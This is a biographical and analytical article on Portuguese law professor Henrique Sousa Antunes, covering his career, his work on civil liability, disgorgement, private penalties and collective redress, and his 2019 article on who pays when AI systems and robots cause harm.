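# Henrique Sousa Antunes: his career in Portuguese private law and his work on liability for artificial intelligence

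## Education, university posts and present roles

Henrique Sousa Antunes is a Portuguese legal scholar who teaches private law at the Lisbon School of the Faculty of Law of Universidade Católica Portuguesa (Católica), the Catholic University of Portugal. Private law covers what people and businesses owe one another under contracts, through property and as compensation. His main subject is civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm. He works mostly on non-contractual liability, which English-speaking lawyers call tort. He took all his degrees at Católica, has taught there since 1993 and headed the Lisbon School from 2011 to 2013. Since the late 2010s he has also written on who should pay when artificial intelligence causes harm. His university research profile lists a 98-page book on the question from 2025.

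Most public discussion of AI law concerns regulation. The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, sets duties for companies that develop or use AI systems, and public authorities can fine companies that breach them. These fines go to public funds, so a patient harmed by a diagnostic program gets nothing from them and still has to find someone who owes compensation under private law. França (2026), in *Regras para IA*, asked listeners of the Portuguese station Rádio Observador how a person harmed by AI-generated content can prove the causal link when not even specialists can explain how the system works. Lawyers faced versions of this problem long before, with factories, trains and cars, and the debate about AI still uses the bases of liability they developed then.

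### One accident, decided three times

A baker's delivery van turns into a side street and hits a cyclist. She breaks her wrist and misses three weeks of work. The driver, an employee of the baker, says he braked at once but the brakes failed. She suspects he was looking at his phone. Nobody else saw it.

Fault-based liability, which Portuguese texts also call subjective liability, arises only if the person sued acted intentionally or carelessly. The driver was careless if he did not act as a reasonably careful person would have in his place, and under Article 487 of the Portuguese Civil Code the injured person normally has to prove fault. The cyclist can't prove it because she only suspects that the driver was on his phone, and he denies it. She therefore bears her own losses, even if she is right.

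Presumed fault keeps the same standard of fault but moves the burden of proof to the driver, who must now show that he was not at fault. Without a witness he cannot do that either, so he pays. If a dashboard camera recorded a modest speed, two hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake, he owes nothing. The Code presumes fault in a limited set of situations, including dangerous activities (Article 493(2)) and driving a vehicle on someone else's behalf (Article 503(3)). The second covers the baker's employee, so a Portuguese court would in fact presume that he was at fault.

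Strict liability is liability without fault, based on the risk that a person or business creates or controls. The camera does not help the baker here. Failing brakes are a risk of the van, and because the baker controls the van and uses it for his own business, Article 503(1) makes him liable for the harm even though neither he nor his employee did anything wrong. His defences concern the cause of the accident, not his own care. For example, he is not liable if the cyclist caused the crash by riding through a red light. The Code also caps what he owes when nobody is at fault. In practice, compulsory motor insurance covers the compensation, which is a large part of why bakers can bear the rule.

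Road accidents are a convenient teaching case because all three bases of liability apply to them at once. The Centro de Investigação de Direito Privado, a research centre at the University of Lisbon, gives them a joint lecture in its *IX Curso de Pós-Graduação em Direito da Responsabilidade Civil*, a postgraduate course that runs from September 2026 to January 2027. Sousa Antunes wrote the notes on the fault provisions, Articles 487 to 491, for the commentary on the Civil Code that his faculty published in 2018.

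Two features of the scheme matter for everything he later wrote on AI. First, Portuguese judges may not extend strict liability themselves, since Article 483(2) confines it to cases that a statute specifies. A statute covers vehicles, but whether legislators should pass one for AI systems, and whom it should bind, is a political choice as well as a legal one. Second, the cyclist had to prove under every rule that the van caused her injury. This is quick to prove with a van and a broken wrist, but takes much longer if a program ranked a patient as low priority and the patient then got worse, because the illness might have run the same course anyway. Even if a court presumes fault or does not require it, it must still answer França's question about causation.

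### Degrees and ranks

The fullest record of his career up to 2019 is his own *Curriculum Vitae* (Sousa Antunes, 2019), which gives dates, marks and supervisors. He finished his law degree in 1993 with an average of 16 out of 20. He completed his master's in 1998, with a thesis on the liability of people who must supervise someone incapable of looking after themselves, and his doctorate in 2010, with a thesis on unlawful profits and punishment in non-contractual liability. The examiners unanimously gave both theses 18 out of 20.

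Mário Júlio de Almeida Costa supervised both. He was a former minister of justice who wrote a standard Portuguese treatise on the law of obligations, the part of private law that deals with contracts, debts and compensation. Sousa Antunes assisted him in the obligations course from 1994 to 2003, collaborated on the 2001 edition of Almeida Costa's introduction to civil law and sat on the committee for the volume of essays that colleagues dedicated to Almeida Costa in 2002. In 2012 they published a joint article on what a party owes if it negotiates a contract and then refuses to sign it without good reason.

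Sousa Antunes was a trainee assistant from 1993 to 1998 and an assistant from 1998 to 2010, so he had taught for seventeen years before he received his doctorate in 2010. He became an assistant professor that same year and an associate professor in 2017, each time after a formal competition.

He sat on the management board of the Lisbon School from 2002 to 2005, while still an assistant. In 2011, a year after his doctorate, he became the school's dean (*diretor* in Portuguese), a post he held until 2013. In 2014 he won the school's alumni prize, which former students award by open vote. Five graduating classes had earlier chosen him as their patron, when each class still elected a teacher to that role.

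### Teaching

Antunes is in charge of the law of obligations, property law and consumer law at Católica Lisbon School of Law, according to its staff page, *Henrique Sousa Antunes*, as it stood in February 2026. He first taught obligations and property as an assistant to older professors, then took over property in 2006 and obligations in 2010. His textbook on property, *Direitos Reais*, appeared in 2017. He has taught consumer law to master's students in Portuguese and in English. In his early years he also taught Roman law and European Community law, and for more than a decade, with gaps, he taught basic law to students of economics, management, languages and communication.

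The postgraduate courses are more relevant to his later work. By 2019 Sousa Antunes had lectured on liability in sport, construction and public hospitals, liability for clinical errors and environmental damage, and parents' liability for their children's unlawful acts. Each course applied the same core rules of the Civil Code to different facts. For instance, a patient has trouble showing what went wrong in surgery, and a factory's neighbour has trouble tracing a pollutant. He also taught property rights in 2014 and punitive damages in 2018 at the Centro de Estudos Judiciários, which trains Portuguese judges and prosecutors, and sat on panels that select its entrants.

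By the end of 2019 he had supervised or was supervising nineteen master's students. Most wrote on some form of liability, such as liability for genetically modified organisms or for the lost chance of winning a lawsuit, and one wrote on insurance for self-driving cars. His doctoral student Tito Rendas worked on copyright and technological change. By June 2024, when both men spoke at a University of Oslo round table, Rendas was executive dean of the Católica Global School of Law, the faculty's unit for international teaching.

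### Public work in Portugal

Outside the university, Sousa Antunes has done most of his public work on land. The 18th constitutional government, in office from 2009 to 2011, appointed him to the committee to draft a new land law. Such laws affect property rights because planning rules limit what owners may do with a plot, including whether they may build on it. In December 2013 he spoke at a University of Lisbon conference on the bill for a framework law on land, planning and urban development. Parliament passed it as Law 31/2014 of 30 May, and he wrote about the finished law in an article with six colleagues.

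In January 2016 the minister of national defence named him to the Maritime Public Domain Commission, in a seat for a person "of recognised merit". The chief of the naval staff, who heads the National Maritime Authority, had proposed him. The commission advises on the coastal waters, beaches and strip of shore that belong to the state. A property lawyer is useful there because a private owner who claims part of the strip must, as a rule, prove that it was already in private hands before the end of 1864. In November 2019 he still listed the seat among his current activities. His university's more recent biographies of him don't mention it, but they are short and leave out most things.

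He is also a member of the Portuguese bar and has acted as a consultant to the Portuguese Republic before the Court of Justice of the European Union. As law professors in Portugal commonly do, he does paid work in arbitration and writing legal opinions. A legal opinion (*parecer*) is a reasoned answer to a legal question that a client can put before a court or tribunal. Most are not published, but one of his appeared in the bar association's journal in 2017. It concerns whether a debtor's signature on a bill of exchange held by the creditor replaces the old debt with a new one, or whether the creditor takes the bill as payment.

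### Roles in 2026

He still teaches at Universidade Católica Portuguesa, but his exact rank is unclear. The faculty's staff page listed him as an associate professor in February 2026, as did his university research profile in March. However, *Direito e Prática da Inteligência Artificial*, the university's brochure for a course that ran from 11 March to 13 May 2026, describes him as *professor catedrático* (full professor), the highest rank.

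The brochure is probably right. It dates from after 19 November 2025, since it mentions a European Commission proposal of that date. The staff page and the research profile share one biography word for word, and nobody seems to have revised it for some time, as the Oslo organisers were already using its opening sentence in 2024. The promotion must still be fairly recent, because the bookseller Bokus' page for *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, which he co-edited in 2024, has a differently worded biography that also calls him an associate professor. A promotion in 2024 or 2025 would fit this evidence, but that is an inference without an appointment notice to confirm it.

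His tie to the Católica Research Centre for the Future of Law, the faculty's research centre, needs a similar check, because the university's database lists him and his colleagues as members under a project with an end date of 31 December 2025. The centre evidently continued after the project ended. Romeira (2026), in *Como salvaguardar a pessoa humana na era da IA*, reported on 30 September 2026 that the centre's research group on law and AI would hold another session of its debate series, ColloquIA, on 15 October. Sousa Antunes was one of four coordinators, with António Cortês and Luís Barreto Xavier from the law faculty and the computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira. The topic was the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* and the protection of the human person in the age of AI. Romeira describes him only as a professor of the faculty in Lisbon, which does not settle his rank.

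He also coordinated the spring 2026 course with Oliveira and Barreto Xavier. The law faculty and the engineering school Instituto Superior Técnico ran it jointly for practising lawyers, judges, regulators and company officers. He taught the session on civil liability, which covered defective products and harm from AI systems, and shared another, on transparency and the explanation of automated decisions, with the engineer Mário Figueiredo. In 1993, his first year of teaching, Sousa Antunes had been Barreto Xavier's assistant in a law course for management students.

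The university's database lists his publications under "Antunes, H. S." Two other members of the research centre, J. E. Antunes and A. F. M. Antunes, share his surname.

He is due to give his next lecture on the subject outside Católica in January 2027, a class on AI and civil liability in the University of Lisbon course that treats road accidents under all three bases. The Centro de Investigação de Direito Privado has placed the class in a final module on new areas of liability, which also covers data protection, digital platforms and the environment. One of the course's two scientific coordinators is António Menezes Cordeiro, whom Sousa Antunes assisted in property law from 1997 to 2001.

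## Research on damages and European projects before AI

Sousa Antunes's two theses deal with who pays for harm and how much. Several of his European projects grew out of another subject, court actions on behalf of large groups. He had published on both subjects before he turned to AI.

### Children and their supervisors

A four-year-old who scratches a row of parked cars with a stone is not legally at fault. Fault requires some ability to understand and control one's acts, and Article 488(2) of the Civil Code presumes that children under seven lack it. Article 489 lets a court make the child pay as a matter of fairness, but only if the car owners cannot get the money from whoever should have been supervising the child.

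The owners can therefore seek compensation from the supervisor under Article 491. If the law or a contract obliges someone to supervise a person with a "natural incapacity", the supervisor is liable for the harm that person does to others. The supervisor is usually a parent, but the rule also covers institutions and people who look after incapable adults. Supervisors escape liability if they prove that they supervised properly or that the harm would have happened even if they had. The law presumes the supervisor's fault, and parents are liable for their own failure to supervise rather than for the child's act.

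Abreu (2025), in *O dever de vigilância dos pais como dever de educação*, gives the usual reasons for presuming that parents are at fault when their child causes harm. Parents know what they did to watch the child and can prove it more easily than a stranger can disprove it. They also tend to have money when the child has none. England and Austria have no special rule for parents, while Germany, Greece and Switzerland presume fault as Portugal does. Courts in France, Italy and Spain have in practice made parents strictly liable, and Belgium recently did so by statute for children up to sixteen.

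Sousa Antunes published his master's thesis on Article 491 in 2000, and a court of appeal later relied on it in deciding whether the article still applies once a child is old enough to be at fault. In March 2000, a nine-year-old boy on a bicycle had hit a three-year-old girl in a quiet dead-end street, and she needed hospital treatment. Her parents claimed €50,460 from his parents, plus future medical costs. The trial court refused to apply Article 491 because a nine-year-old is not presumed to lack understanding. In *Processo nº 2654/03.7TBPBL.C1* (2013), the Tribunal da Relação de Coimbra rejected that reading, citing the book, among other works, for the view that being a minor is itself a sign of natural incapacity. On this view, the parents' duty lasts until the child comes of age, and an older child and the parents can both be liable for the same harm.

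The girl's parents still lost, because the court could not find that the boy had done anything unlawful. Nobody could establish how fast he was riding, where on the road he hit her or whether she had run out in front of him. Article 491 presumes only that the child's parents were at fault, so the injured person must still prove the child's unlawful act and the harm. The judges added that a nine-year-old does not need a parent beside him on a street with few cars, and that the three-year-old girl had no adult with her either.

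Proper supervision is harder to define. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a good upbringing did not excuse parents who had given their thirteen-year-old son an air rifle. They needed to show that they had taught him to use it safely and had checked that he did. In 2020 the court ruled against the parents of a fourteen-year-old girl who pulled the control stick of an ultralight aircraft on her first flight, because they had not told her to obey the pilot and touch nothing. Abreu summarises 37 rulings from 1977 to 2023 and finds that the child's upbringing came up in 23 of them, with a clear tendency to turn the duty to watch a child into a duty to educate the child.

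Abreu objects that a poor upbringing does not normally lead a child to injure strangers, so it does not meet the Code's test of causation. Inferring the bad upbringing from the injury is also circular. The objection seems to me only partly right when courts use upbringing to help parents, as they did in 1979 after four boys lit a bonfire that burned down a barn. The objection is much stronger when courts use upbringing against parents. Parents can show where they were on a given afternoon, but they can hardly prove nine years of good upbringing. Requiring that proof brings presumed fault close to strict liability.

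### A wrong that pays

Suppose a festival organiser uses a field as a car park for a weekend, knowing that the owner has not agreed. A thousand drivers pay €20 each. Attendants and signs cost €5,000, which leaves a profit of €15,000. The owner had no plans for the field, and repairing the grass costs her €500.

If damages only cover the owner's loss, the organiser pays €500, keeps €14,500 and has an incentive to do the same next summer. Portuguese lawyers usually look to unjust enrichment for the rest. This separate part of private law makes people return what they obtained at someone else's expense without a legal ground, and it might bring the owner a fair rent for the weekend. Sousa Antunes considers it inadequate, both in scope and in what it gives the claimant. In his doctoral thesis, published in 2011, he argued that civil liability should itself take the profit from the wrongdoer,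 which lawyers call disgorgement. He restated the argument, quoting the thesis at length, in a chapter of *Novos Desafios da Responsabilidade Civil* (Barbosa, Rosenvald and Muniz, 2019).

He starts from Article 562 of the Code, which requires a person who must repair damage to restore the situation that would have existed without the wrong. Lawyers normally apply this to the victim alone, but without the wrong the organiser would not have the €15,000 either. Sousa Antunes calls it a fiction to restore only the victim's side of that situation.

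Article 562 applies only to someone who must repair damage. One objection to the thesis is therefore that if the owner has lost €500, that is the only damage, because the organiser's profit is not a loss to anybody. Antunes replies that damage need not be financial, and this argument gives the thesis its subtitle, "a sua legitimação pelo dano" (their legitimation through damage). Article 496 compensates non-financial damage that is serious enough to deserve legal protection, and he argues that the owner suffers such damage whenever somebody culpably sacrifices her rights for their own gain. In *Disgorgement of profits in Portugal* (Antunes, 2015), he describes it as damage born of "a rupture in the fair patrimonial relationship between individuals", which he argues can be repaired only by handing over the gain.

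He wrote that chapter for a comparative volume, *Disgorgement of Profits* (Hondius and Janssen, 2015), which came out of a 2014 congress of the International Academy of Comparative Law. The editors set out arguments for and against such remedies without taking a side.

Sousa Antunes's argument depends almost entirely on accepting this second kind of damage. Courts usually measure non-financial damage by what the victim went through. Here the amount depends on the wrongdoer's gain, so an owner who doesn't mind the tyre marks receives the same €15,000 as one who is outraged. A sceptic could fairly object that he has simply relabelled the organiser's profit as the owner's harm.

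This problem affects his argument from legislation less. The EU directives on intellectual property (2004) and trade secrets (2016) require judges to consider the infringer's unfair profits when they set damages. He thinks the aim is to discourage people from living off what belongs to others, which applies to land as much as to patents or trade secrets. He goes further than the directives, though, which make the profit one factor in the calculation and do not require the infringer to hand over all of it.

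### Punishment in private law

Sousa Antunes does not consider disgorgement a punishment, because it takes away the €15,000 profit and leaves the organiser no richer than before. He would normally let the organiser deduct costs, but in very blameworthy cases a judge could order the organiser to hand over the gross receipts, here €20,000, which would begin to have a punitive effect. He goes further and also defends a private penalty, a sum the wrongdoer pays to the victim on top of compensation.

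Most continental lawyers reject this. They hold that damages exist to compensate, that only the state may punish, and that a victim who receives more than she lost gets a windfall. The European Commission's 2013 recommendation on collective redress calls for a ban on punitive damages, and the 2014 directive on competition damages rules out overcompensation. Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, who co-edited the volume in which he made his proposals, had rejected punitive damages in a 2017 textbook.

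Sousa Antunes replies that the law already contains private sanctions. For instance, the parties to a contract may agree that whoever breaches it will pay the other a penalty. He also criticises the public alternative, in which an authority imposes a fine for an administrative offence. Portugal deals with many wrongs this way. He accepts this for rules that organise an economic activity, such as a record producer's duty to report to the cultural inspectorate. But the Copyright Code treats leaving an author's name off a work in the same way. The state then collects the money for a wrong done to the author, and the offender may still profit, because the general statute on these offences limits how far an authority can raise a fine to reflect the gain. He argues that when a wrong is essentially against one person, that person should receive the penalty, and that the sum is not a windfall because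 the damage they suffered is the reason for it.

He also finds support in *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2014), in which the European Court of Human Rights ordered Turkey to pay €30 million for the relatives of missing people and €60 million for Greek Cypriot residents of the Karpas peninsula. In a concurring opinion, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, also a professor at Católica, called these punitive damages, partly because nobody had identified the individual victims in Karpas. But the court described both sums as compensation for non-financial harm, so the case supports Sousa Antunes's argument only if Pinto de Albuquerque's reading is correct.

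### The 2019 draft

In his chapter for Barbosa and colleagues, he proposed two amendments to the Civil Code based on this argument. Under the amended Article 564(1), compensation would cover the loss, the benefits the victim missed out on because of the wrong, and the wrongdoer's profits. A new Article 483-A would let a court impose a penalty, at the victim's request, on anyone who intentionally violates another person's right. The judge would consider how serious the wrong was, how much the defendant gained from it, whether the defendant had done it before, and the financial means of both sides. The penalty would be paid to the victim, and insurance could not cover it.

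The penalty could not exceed three times the profit, or three times the damage if that is higher. The festival organiser would therefore face up to €45,000 on top of compensation and disgorgement. Sousa Antunes points out that Portuguese law already uses this multiple. Someone who uses trickery to lure another person's wild animals out of their enclosure and cannot return them owes three times the animals' value. An employer who culpably prevents a worker from taking holidays owes three times the pay for the missing days.

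A French reform draft of 2017 set a higher ceiling, ten times the profit, but covered only deliberate wrongs committed for gain. Sousa Antunes also wanted to cover spite. Because spiteful acts can cause great damage without producing a profit, he made damage the alternative measure. His draft protects only absolute rights, which hold against everyone, such as property or personality rights, so anyone who wants a penalty for breach of contract must write one into the contract.

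The draft lists loss and profit side by side but does not specify whether the €500 for the grass counts as one of the organiser's costs. If it does not, he ends up €500 worse off than if he had never used the field, which does not quite fit the claim that disgorgement merely returns him to his starting point. A more serious difficulty is that the penalty does not apply if the act is a crime, because Sousa Antunes thinks a private sanction cannot replace criminal punishment. The owner of the field could thus receive up to €45,000 extra, while the victim of a theft could receive nothing extra.

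### One claim for everyone

Both theses are mainly about one victim and one defendant, but many profitable wrongs cause small losses to many people. A phone company that overcharges two million customers by €3 each gains €6 million, and no customer will sue over €3. In collective redress, one claimant sues on behalf of all of them. An opt-in system includes only customers who sign up, while an opt-out system includes everyone except those who withdraw.

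Portugal chose an opt-out system in Law 83/95, which created a general "popular action". Sousa Antunes explained it to foreign lawyers in a national report, available online as *Class Actions, Group Litigation & Other Forms of Collective Litigation* (Antunes, 2020) and in a journal version, *Portugal* (Antunes, 2009). Any citizen with civil and political rights may sue over matters such as public health, the environment or consumer rights, even without a personal stake. Associations and foundations with a relevant purpose may also sue, and local authorities may sue for their residents. Claimants need no mandate from the people they represent. The judgment binds everyone who has not opted out, unless the claim failed for lack of evidence or the judge limits its effect for reasons specific to the case.

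Such a system leaves absent people dependent on a claimant they did not choose, so the law also gives the judge and the Public Prosecutor a role. The judge can dismiss a hopeless claim at the outset and gather evidence without waiting for the parties. The Public Prosecutor can take over if the claimant withdraws or agrees to a settlement that harms the group. The loser must also pay to publish the final judgment in two newspapers.

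A court may fix one sum for the whole group. In his 2019 chapter, Sousa Antunes quotes the procedural law scholar Miguel Teixeira de Sousa, who thinks this sum reflects the defendant's total gain more closely than the victims' total loss. If he is right, Portuguese law has contained something close to disgorgement since 1995, though only for groups.

Many European lawyers distrusted class actions because they associated them with American practice, in which lawyers take a share of the winnings and courts award huge punitive damages. Sousa Antunes argued, with the Italian scholar Michele Taruffo, that a country can have class actions without either. Portugal, for example, forbade lawyers to work for a share of the award. Sousa Antunes's position was unusual because he was also willing to defend punitive sanctions, but he did not make the case for class actions depend on the case for punitive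 sanctions, or the reverse.

He was the rapporteur for Portugal at the conferences on the globalisation of class actions that Deborah Hensler of Stanford and Christopher Hodges of Oxford organised in Oxford in December 2007 and December 2008. The organisers gave national rapporteurs the same questions so that readers could compare their answers. In July 2009 he returned to Oxford for a conference on the costs and funding of litigation, and he wrote the chapter on Portugal for the book that Hodges and two colleagues edited on the subject.

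Britain was then considering whether to adopt an opt-out system of its own. Rachael Mulheron, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, wrote *Reform of Collective Redress in England and Wales* for the Civil Justice Council in 2008. She called the Portuguese system the longest-standing of its kind in Europe. She also reported that at least 87% of group members took part under the opt-out systems of the United States and the Australian state of Victoria, whereas fewer than 30% did in many English opt-in cases. That year she wrote a second paper, *Competition law cases under the opt-out regimes of Australia, Canada and Portugal*, for the British business department (Mulheron, 2008). Sousa Antunes lists the second paper in his CV as a collaboration with her, but the British catalogue record names only Mulheron, so his share of the work is uncertain.

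The European Commission took the opposite view in 2013, recommending opt-in as the general rule. On 16 September 2016, Sousa Antunes spoke on damages at an expert seminar in Leuven titled "Principles for Collective Actions: When EU and Nation-State Principles Collide". He also sat on its five-member scientific committee with Hensler and scholars from Leuven and Tilburg. His CV is the only source for this.

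According to Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025), Law 83/95 is still Portugal's general framework for collective actions, and a decree-law of December 2023 adds rules for consumer cases to carry out the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. The law firm CMS notes that Portugal still has no specific opt-in procedure, although claimants with similar cases can join them in one lawsuit.

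### Other European roles

According to his 2019 CV, Sousa Antunes is a member of the European Law Institute, an independent association of judges, practising lawyers and academics that proposes improvements to European law. He joined its special interest group on contract, tort and property. He also sat on the advisory committee for its statement on collective redress and competition damages, which responded to the European Commission's 2013 plans. Such committees comment on a separate project team's drafts. Other members of his committee included Koen Lenaerts, then vice-president of the EU Court of Justice, Advocate General Nils Wahl and the Danish consumer ombudsman Henrik Øe. The CV is the only source for Sousa Antunes's roles at the institute.

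Sousa Antunes also worked with the European Foundation Centre in Brussels, which represented charitable foundations and pressed for laws that would let them work across borders. He reports that he belonged to its legal committee and to its task forces on legal and tax reform, but no other source confirms the memberships. He wrote the centre's guides to Portuguese foundation law, the editions of 2007 to 2009 with the lawyer and politician Rui Machete and the 2013 edition alone. He and Machete had proposed a reform of Portuguese foundation law in 2004, and in 2013 they published an article on the *Fundatio Europaea*, a planned European legal form for foundations that the European Commission later abandoned.

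From September 2013 to September 2015 he took part in a project to train national judges in EU competition law, because victims of cartels bring their damages claims in national courts. The database of Universidade Católica Portuguesa lists him among twelve participants, with his colleague Sofia Oliveira Pais first, but does not record what he taught. He wrote about the restitution of illegal profits and opt-out actions in competition cases for a book that Pais edited in 2016.

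Sousa Antunes has advised the Portuguese Republic before the EU Court of Justice. His CV is again the only source for this role, and it gives no case or date. The court interprets EU law for national courts and hears cases against member states. Governments may submit their views even in cases that began in another country.

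## The 2019 article on robots and the turn to AI

The earliest talk on robots that Sousa Antunes lists in his CV took place in Rio de Janeiro on 9 November 2017. He discussed civil liability and robotics with Judith Martins-Costa, a Brazilian scholar of private law, and Daniel Dias, at a conference that his research centre organised with the law school of the Fundação Getúlio Vargas. In May 2018 he spoke on AI and civil liability in a course at the Lisbon law firm PLMJ, and in November at a Lisbon conference that he had helped organise. He also kept up his older subjects, speaking in Coimbra on disgorgement and private penalties three days before the Lisbon conference.

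### The research group and its book

The Lisbon conference was an initiative of Law and Artificial Intelligence, a research group at Católica that Sousa Antunes led with Arlindo Oliveira. The group started in about 2017, according to the preface to *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the book that came out of its work. It brought together people from law, computer science, neuroscience and ethics. It also held late-afternoon talks called Café IA, and Sousa Antunes and Martins-Costa continued their discussion of liability at one in October 2019. The talks later lapsed. Universidade Católica Portuguesa announced their return in April 2025, with a speaker on negotiating with AI systems that resemble people.

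The book grew out of a research project that ran from January 2019 to December 2021, and Universidade Católica Portuguesa records it as the project's only output. The Católica Research Centre for the Future of Law's *Call for Articles* of February 2021 named Sousa Antunes and Oliveira as the only editors and gave spring 2022 as the publication date. The centre offered €3,000 for each accepted article, although academics usually write such chapters without pay. Springer published the book in 2024, later than planned, with four more editors. They were Pedro Miguel Freitas, who works on criminal law, Clara Martins Pereira, who works on financial law, and Sousa Antunes's Lisbon colleagues Elsa Vaz de Sequeira and Luís Barreto Xavier.

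The book is free to read because ten law firms and some professors and former students paid for the research and the open-access publication. Its 23 chapters cover the technology, its ethical and legal problems, and regulation, on subjects ranging from recommendation systems to deepfakes in criminal trials. Sousa Antunes co-edited the book and co-wrote its two-page preface, but he did not write any of the chapters. The editors are listed alphabetically, so his name coming first doesn't show how much of the work he did.

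He also wrote on his own in these years. In May 2020 Universidade Católica Portuguesa announced his book on the foundations and scope of AI law, first as an e-book. That December he gave a talk for an online workshop in York, and Universidade Católica Portuguesa lists the talk as *Robots: Insights into Liability Implications*. His talks for a Melbourne symposium in 2022 and at the University of Oslo in 2024 were about EU liability proposals. In July 2023 he went beyond liability in *AI, Education and Research*, a talk for a Milan conference on the future of Catholic universities.

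### A smoke detector that stays silent

His first article on the subject is sixteen pages long and appeared in the first volume of *Revista de Direito da Responsabilidade*, an online journal whose editorial committee he sat on. He probably wrote it in 2018, because he describes a European Commission paper from April of that year as dating from "last" April.

In *Inteligência artificial e responsabilidade civil*, Antunes (2019) uses a smart smoke detector to show where existing law fails. The detector sends data from its sensors to an application, which works out whether there is a fire. It can then warn the owner or the fire station, and even open the smart doors for the firefighters. One night there is a fire and no warning. One company made the detector, another analyses the data and a third provides the internet service. The difficulty is deciding which of them should pay if nobody can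 establish what failed.

He gives the example while summarising the Commission's paper, and contrasts it with a delivery drone that takes off, chooses its route and lands without a pilot. If the drone falls on somebody, two sets of strict liability rules already apply, one for aircraft and one for defective products. Although the drone is the more advanced machine, its victim is better off than the owner of the burnt house because the victim knows whom to sue.

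He doesn't say who should pay for the fire, but his general remarks suggest an answer. He argues that new technologies bring users closer together while making it harder to identify who is responsible for harm. Liability should therefore extend to those who merely contribute to the harm or make it easier, since they profit from their services. He also favours presumptions of causation and joint and several liability, under which the injured person can claim the full sum from any one of those liable. If the fire cost the owner €90,000, she could claim all of it from the data company, which would then have to recover the other companies' shares.

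One objection is that the data company may have done nothing wrong. In the 2024 volume, his colleagues Fonseca, Vaz de Sequeira and Barreto Xavier accept joint liability in fault-based cases only if every participant acted unlawfully and culpably, in a way that could have caused the harm. This protects a careful company, but the owner must then prove carelessness inside three businesses she knows nothing about. Antunes would mostly avoid that problem by making liability strict.

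Liability for a cyberattack is even harder to assign, because the attacker is normally anonymous. Antunes considers making the producer liable for weak security, but doubts that a product is defective merely because nobody can update it. The producer might also reply that the software had no vulnerability when the product went on sale.

The faulty update that silenced the alarm could also disable thousands of other detectors. Sousa Antunes expects mass-produced technology to cause increasingly standardised harm, so he wants the law to give more weight to collective redress, in contract as well as in tort. He had been writing about collective claims for a decade by then.

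### A robot on the café terrace

The second half of the article is about robots, which he defines roughly as software in a physical structure that interacts with its surroundings. He discusses the possible legal rules one at a time, without a running example, but they are easier to compare when applied to one hypothetical accident. A café's robot is stacking chairs on the terrace at closing time when it swings one round and breaks a passer-by's arm. Engineers examine the robot and find that it worked as its maker intended.

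A passer-by injured by a robot cannot sue it, because it is no more capable of fault than a small child. Antunes sees the robots of the time as machines that carry out programmed reactions. The passer-by's claim against the manufacturer would probably fail too. Product liability is strict, but she would have to prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused her injury. He adds that the idea of a defect is hard to apply to ethical choices in programming, such as what a machine should sacrifice when it cannot avoid all harm.

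She is left with a claim against the café, and must prove that somebody there was careless under the general rule in Article 483 of the Civil Code and Article 487. Sousa Antunes thinks this burden is too heavy, and considers rules that presume fault or do not require it.

The presumption of fault for dangerous activities in Article 493(2) would help her only if a court accepted that stacking chairs with a robot is dangerous. EU safety standards for machinery may count against that. Antunes replies that danger also depends on how closely and how often an activity affects a person's most basic interests, because the harm is then more likely to be serious. By that test, a robot that lifts patients out of bed would qualify more easily than one that lifts chairs, though he gives no such examples. Brazil's Civil Code favours victims more because it makes liability for risky activities strict.

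Article 493(1) presumes the fault of anyone who has a duty to watch over a thing or an animal. A robot without legal personality has to count as one or the other. Legally it is closer to an object than to a person, so Sousa Antunes rejects Article 491, the rule on supervising people that he had studied in his master's thesis. But he expects people to see robots differently once robots engage their emotions, especially if the robots look human. He predicts that the public will soon reject anything that resembles slavery, and thinks the rules on animals could then serve as a model. The passer-by would gain little from the change, because the café could still escape liability by proving that it had supervised the robot properly.

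Article 502 would help her more. It makes people who use an animal in their own interest strictly liable, but only for harm that comes from the special danger of using it. A court must therefore know what is typical of the species. The typical dangers of animals, such as a horse's kick or a dog's bite, are the same as they were a century ago. Antunes doubts that anyone can list the typical dangers of robots, because their abilities change too quickly.

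### Why he chose the rules on vehicles

Articles 503 to 508, the rules that made the baker liable for his van, cover anything that goes wrong with the vehicle or its driver, without listing specific risks. Sousa Antunes gives the examples of a burst tyre and a driver who collapses with heart trouble. Force majeure is a defence only if the event has nothing to do with how the vehicle works.

Sousa Antunes thinks robots repeat the problem that cars created. People had arranged their surroundings for human beings, and then a machine extended what its user could do and exposed everyone else to new risks. If the vehicle rules covered robots, the café would pay for the broken arm without argument about carelessness, defects or typical dangers. It would avoid liability only if the use of the robot had made no difference to the injury. If the passer-by had been walking backwards while filming the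 sunset, a court could weigh her fault against the risk of the machine instead of dismissing her claim outright.

This argument does not depend on the robot's autonomy. He points out that drivers were strictly liable for decades before anyone built a self-driving car, so the reason for the rule must be the ordinary dangers of machines and the people who use them. This is the article's most useful point, because a court would not have to decide how independently the chair-stacking robot had acted before awarding compensation.

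He is less clear about who could apply the vehicle rules to robots. He calls them much more appropriate than the rules on animals, but does not discuss how Article 483(2) stops judges from extending strict liability. His argument therefore works better as advice to legislators than as a description of the law. Without a new statute, the passer-by would still have to rely on presumed fault.

The comparison with cars is also limited, because cars are similar enough for one set of rules, while "robot" covers surgical machines, toys and vacuum cleaners. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the Commission for legislation, had suggested compulsory insurance only for categories of robot that needed it. Antunes objects that the Parliament gave no criteria for choosing the categories, and that the restriction might leave some victims without effective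 compensation. The first objection is fair, but the second is less convincing for toy robots, because insuring every toy could easily cost more than the harm they do.

He agreed with the Parliament on using motor insurance as a model, but thought it had misunderstood how motor insurance works. The resolution contrasted motor insurance, which supposedly covers human acts and failures, with a future scheme that would take account of everyone in the chain of responsibility. He replied that motor insurance already covers mechanical failures for which nobody is to blame. He also suggested a more charitable reading, that the Parliament was thinking of the driver and wanted manufacturers, programmers and users to take out insurance as well.

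Insurance creates a problem, because a café owner whose insurer pays for every injury the robot causes has less reason to keep it away from the pavement. Sousa Antunes wants strict liability with wide insurance, funded mainly by the companies that produce the technology, but he insists that blameworthy conduct remains the core of civil liability. He therefore proposes that compensation vary with the degree of fault. For breaches of privacy and data protection, he goes further and calls for firm prevention and punishment.

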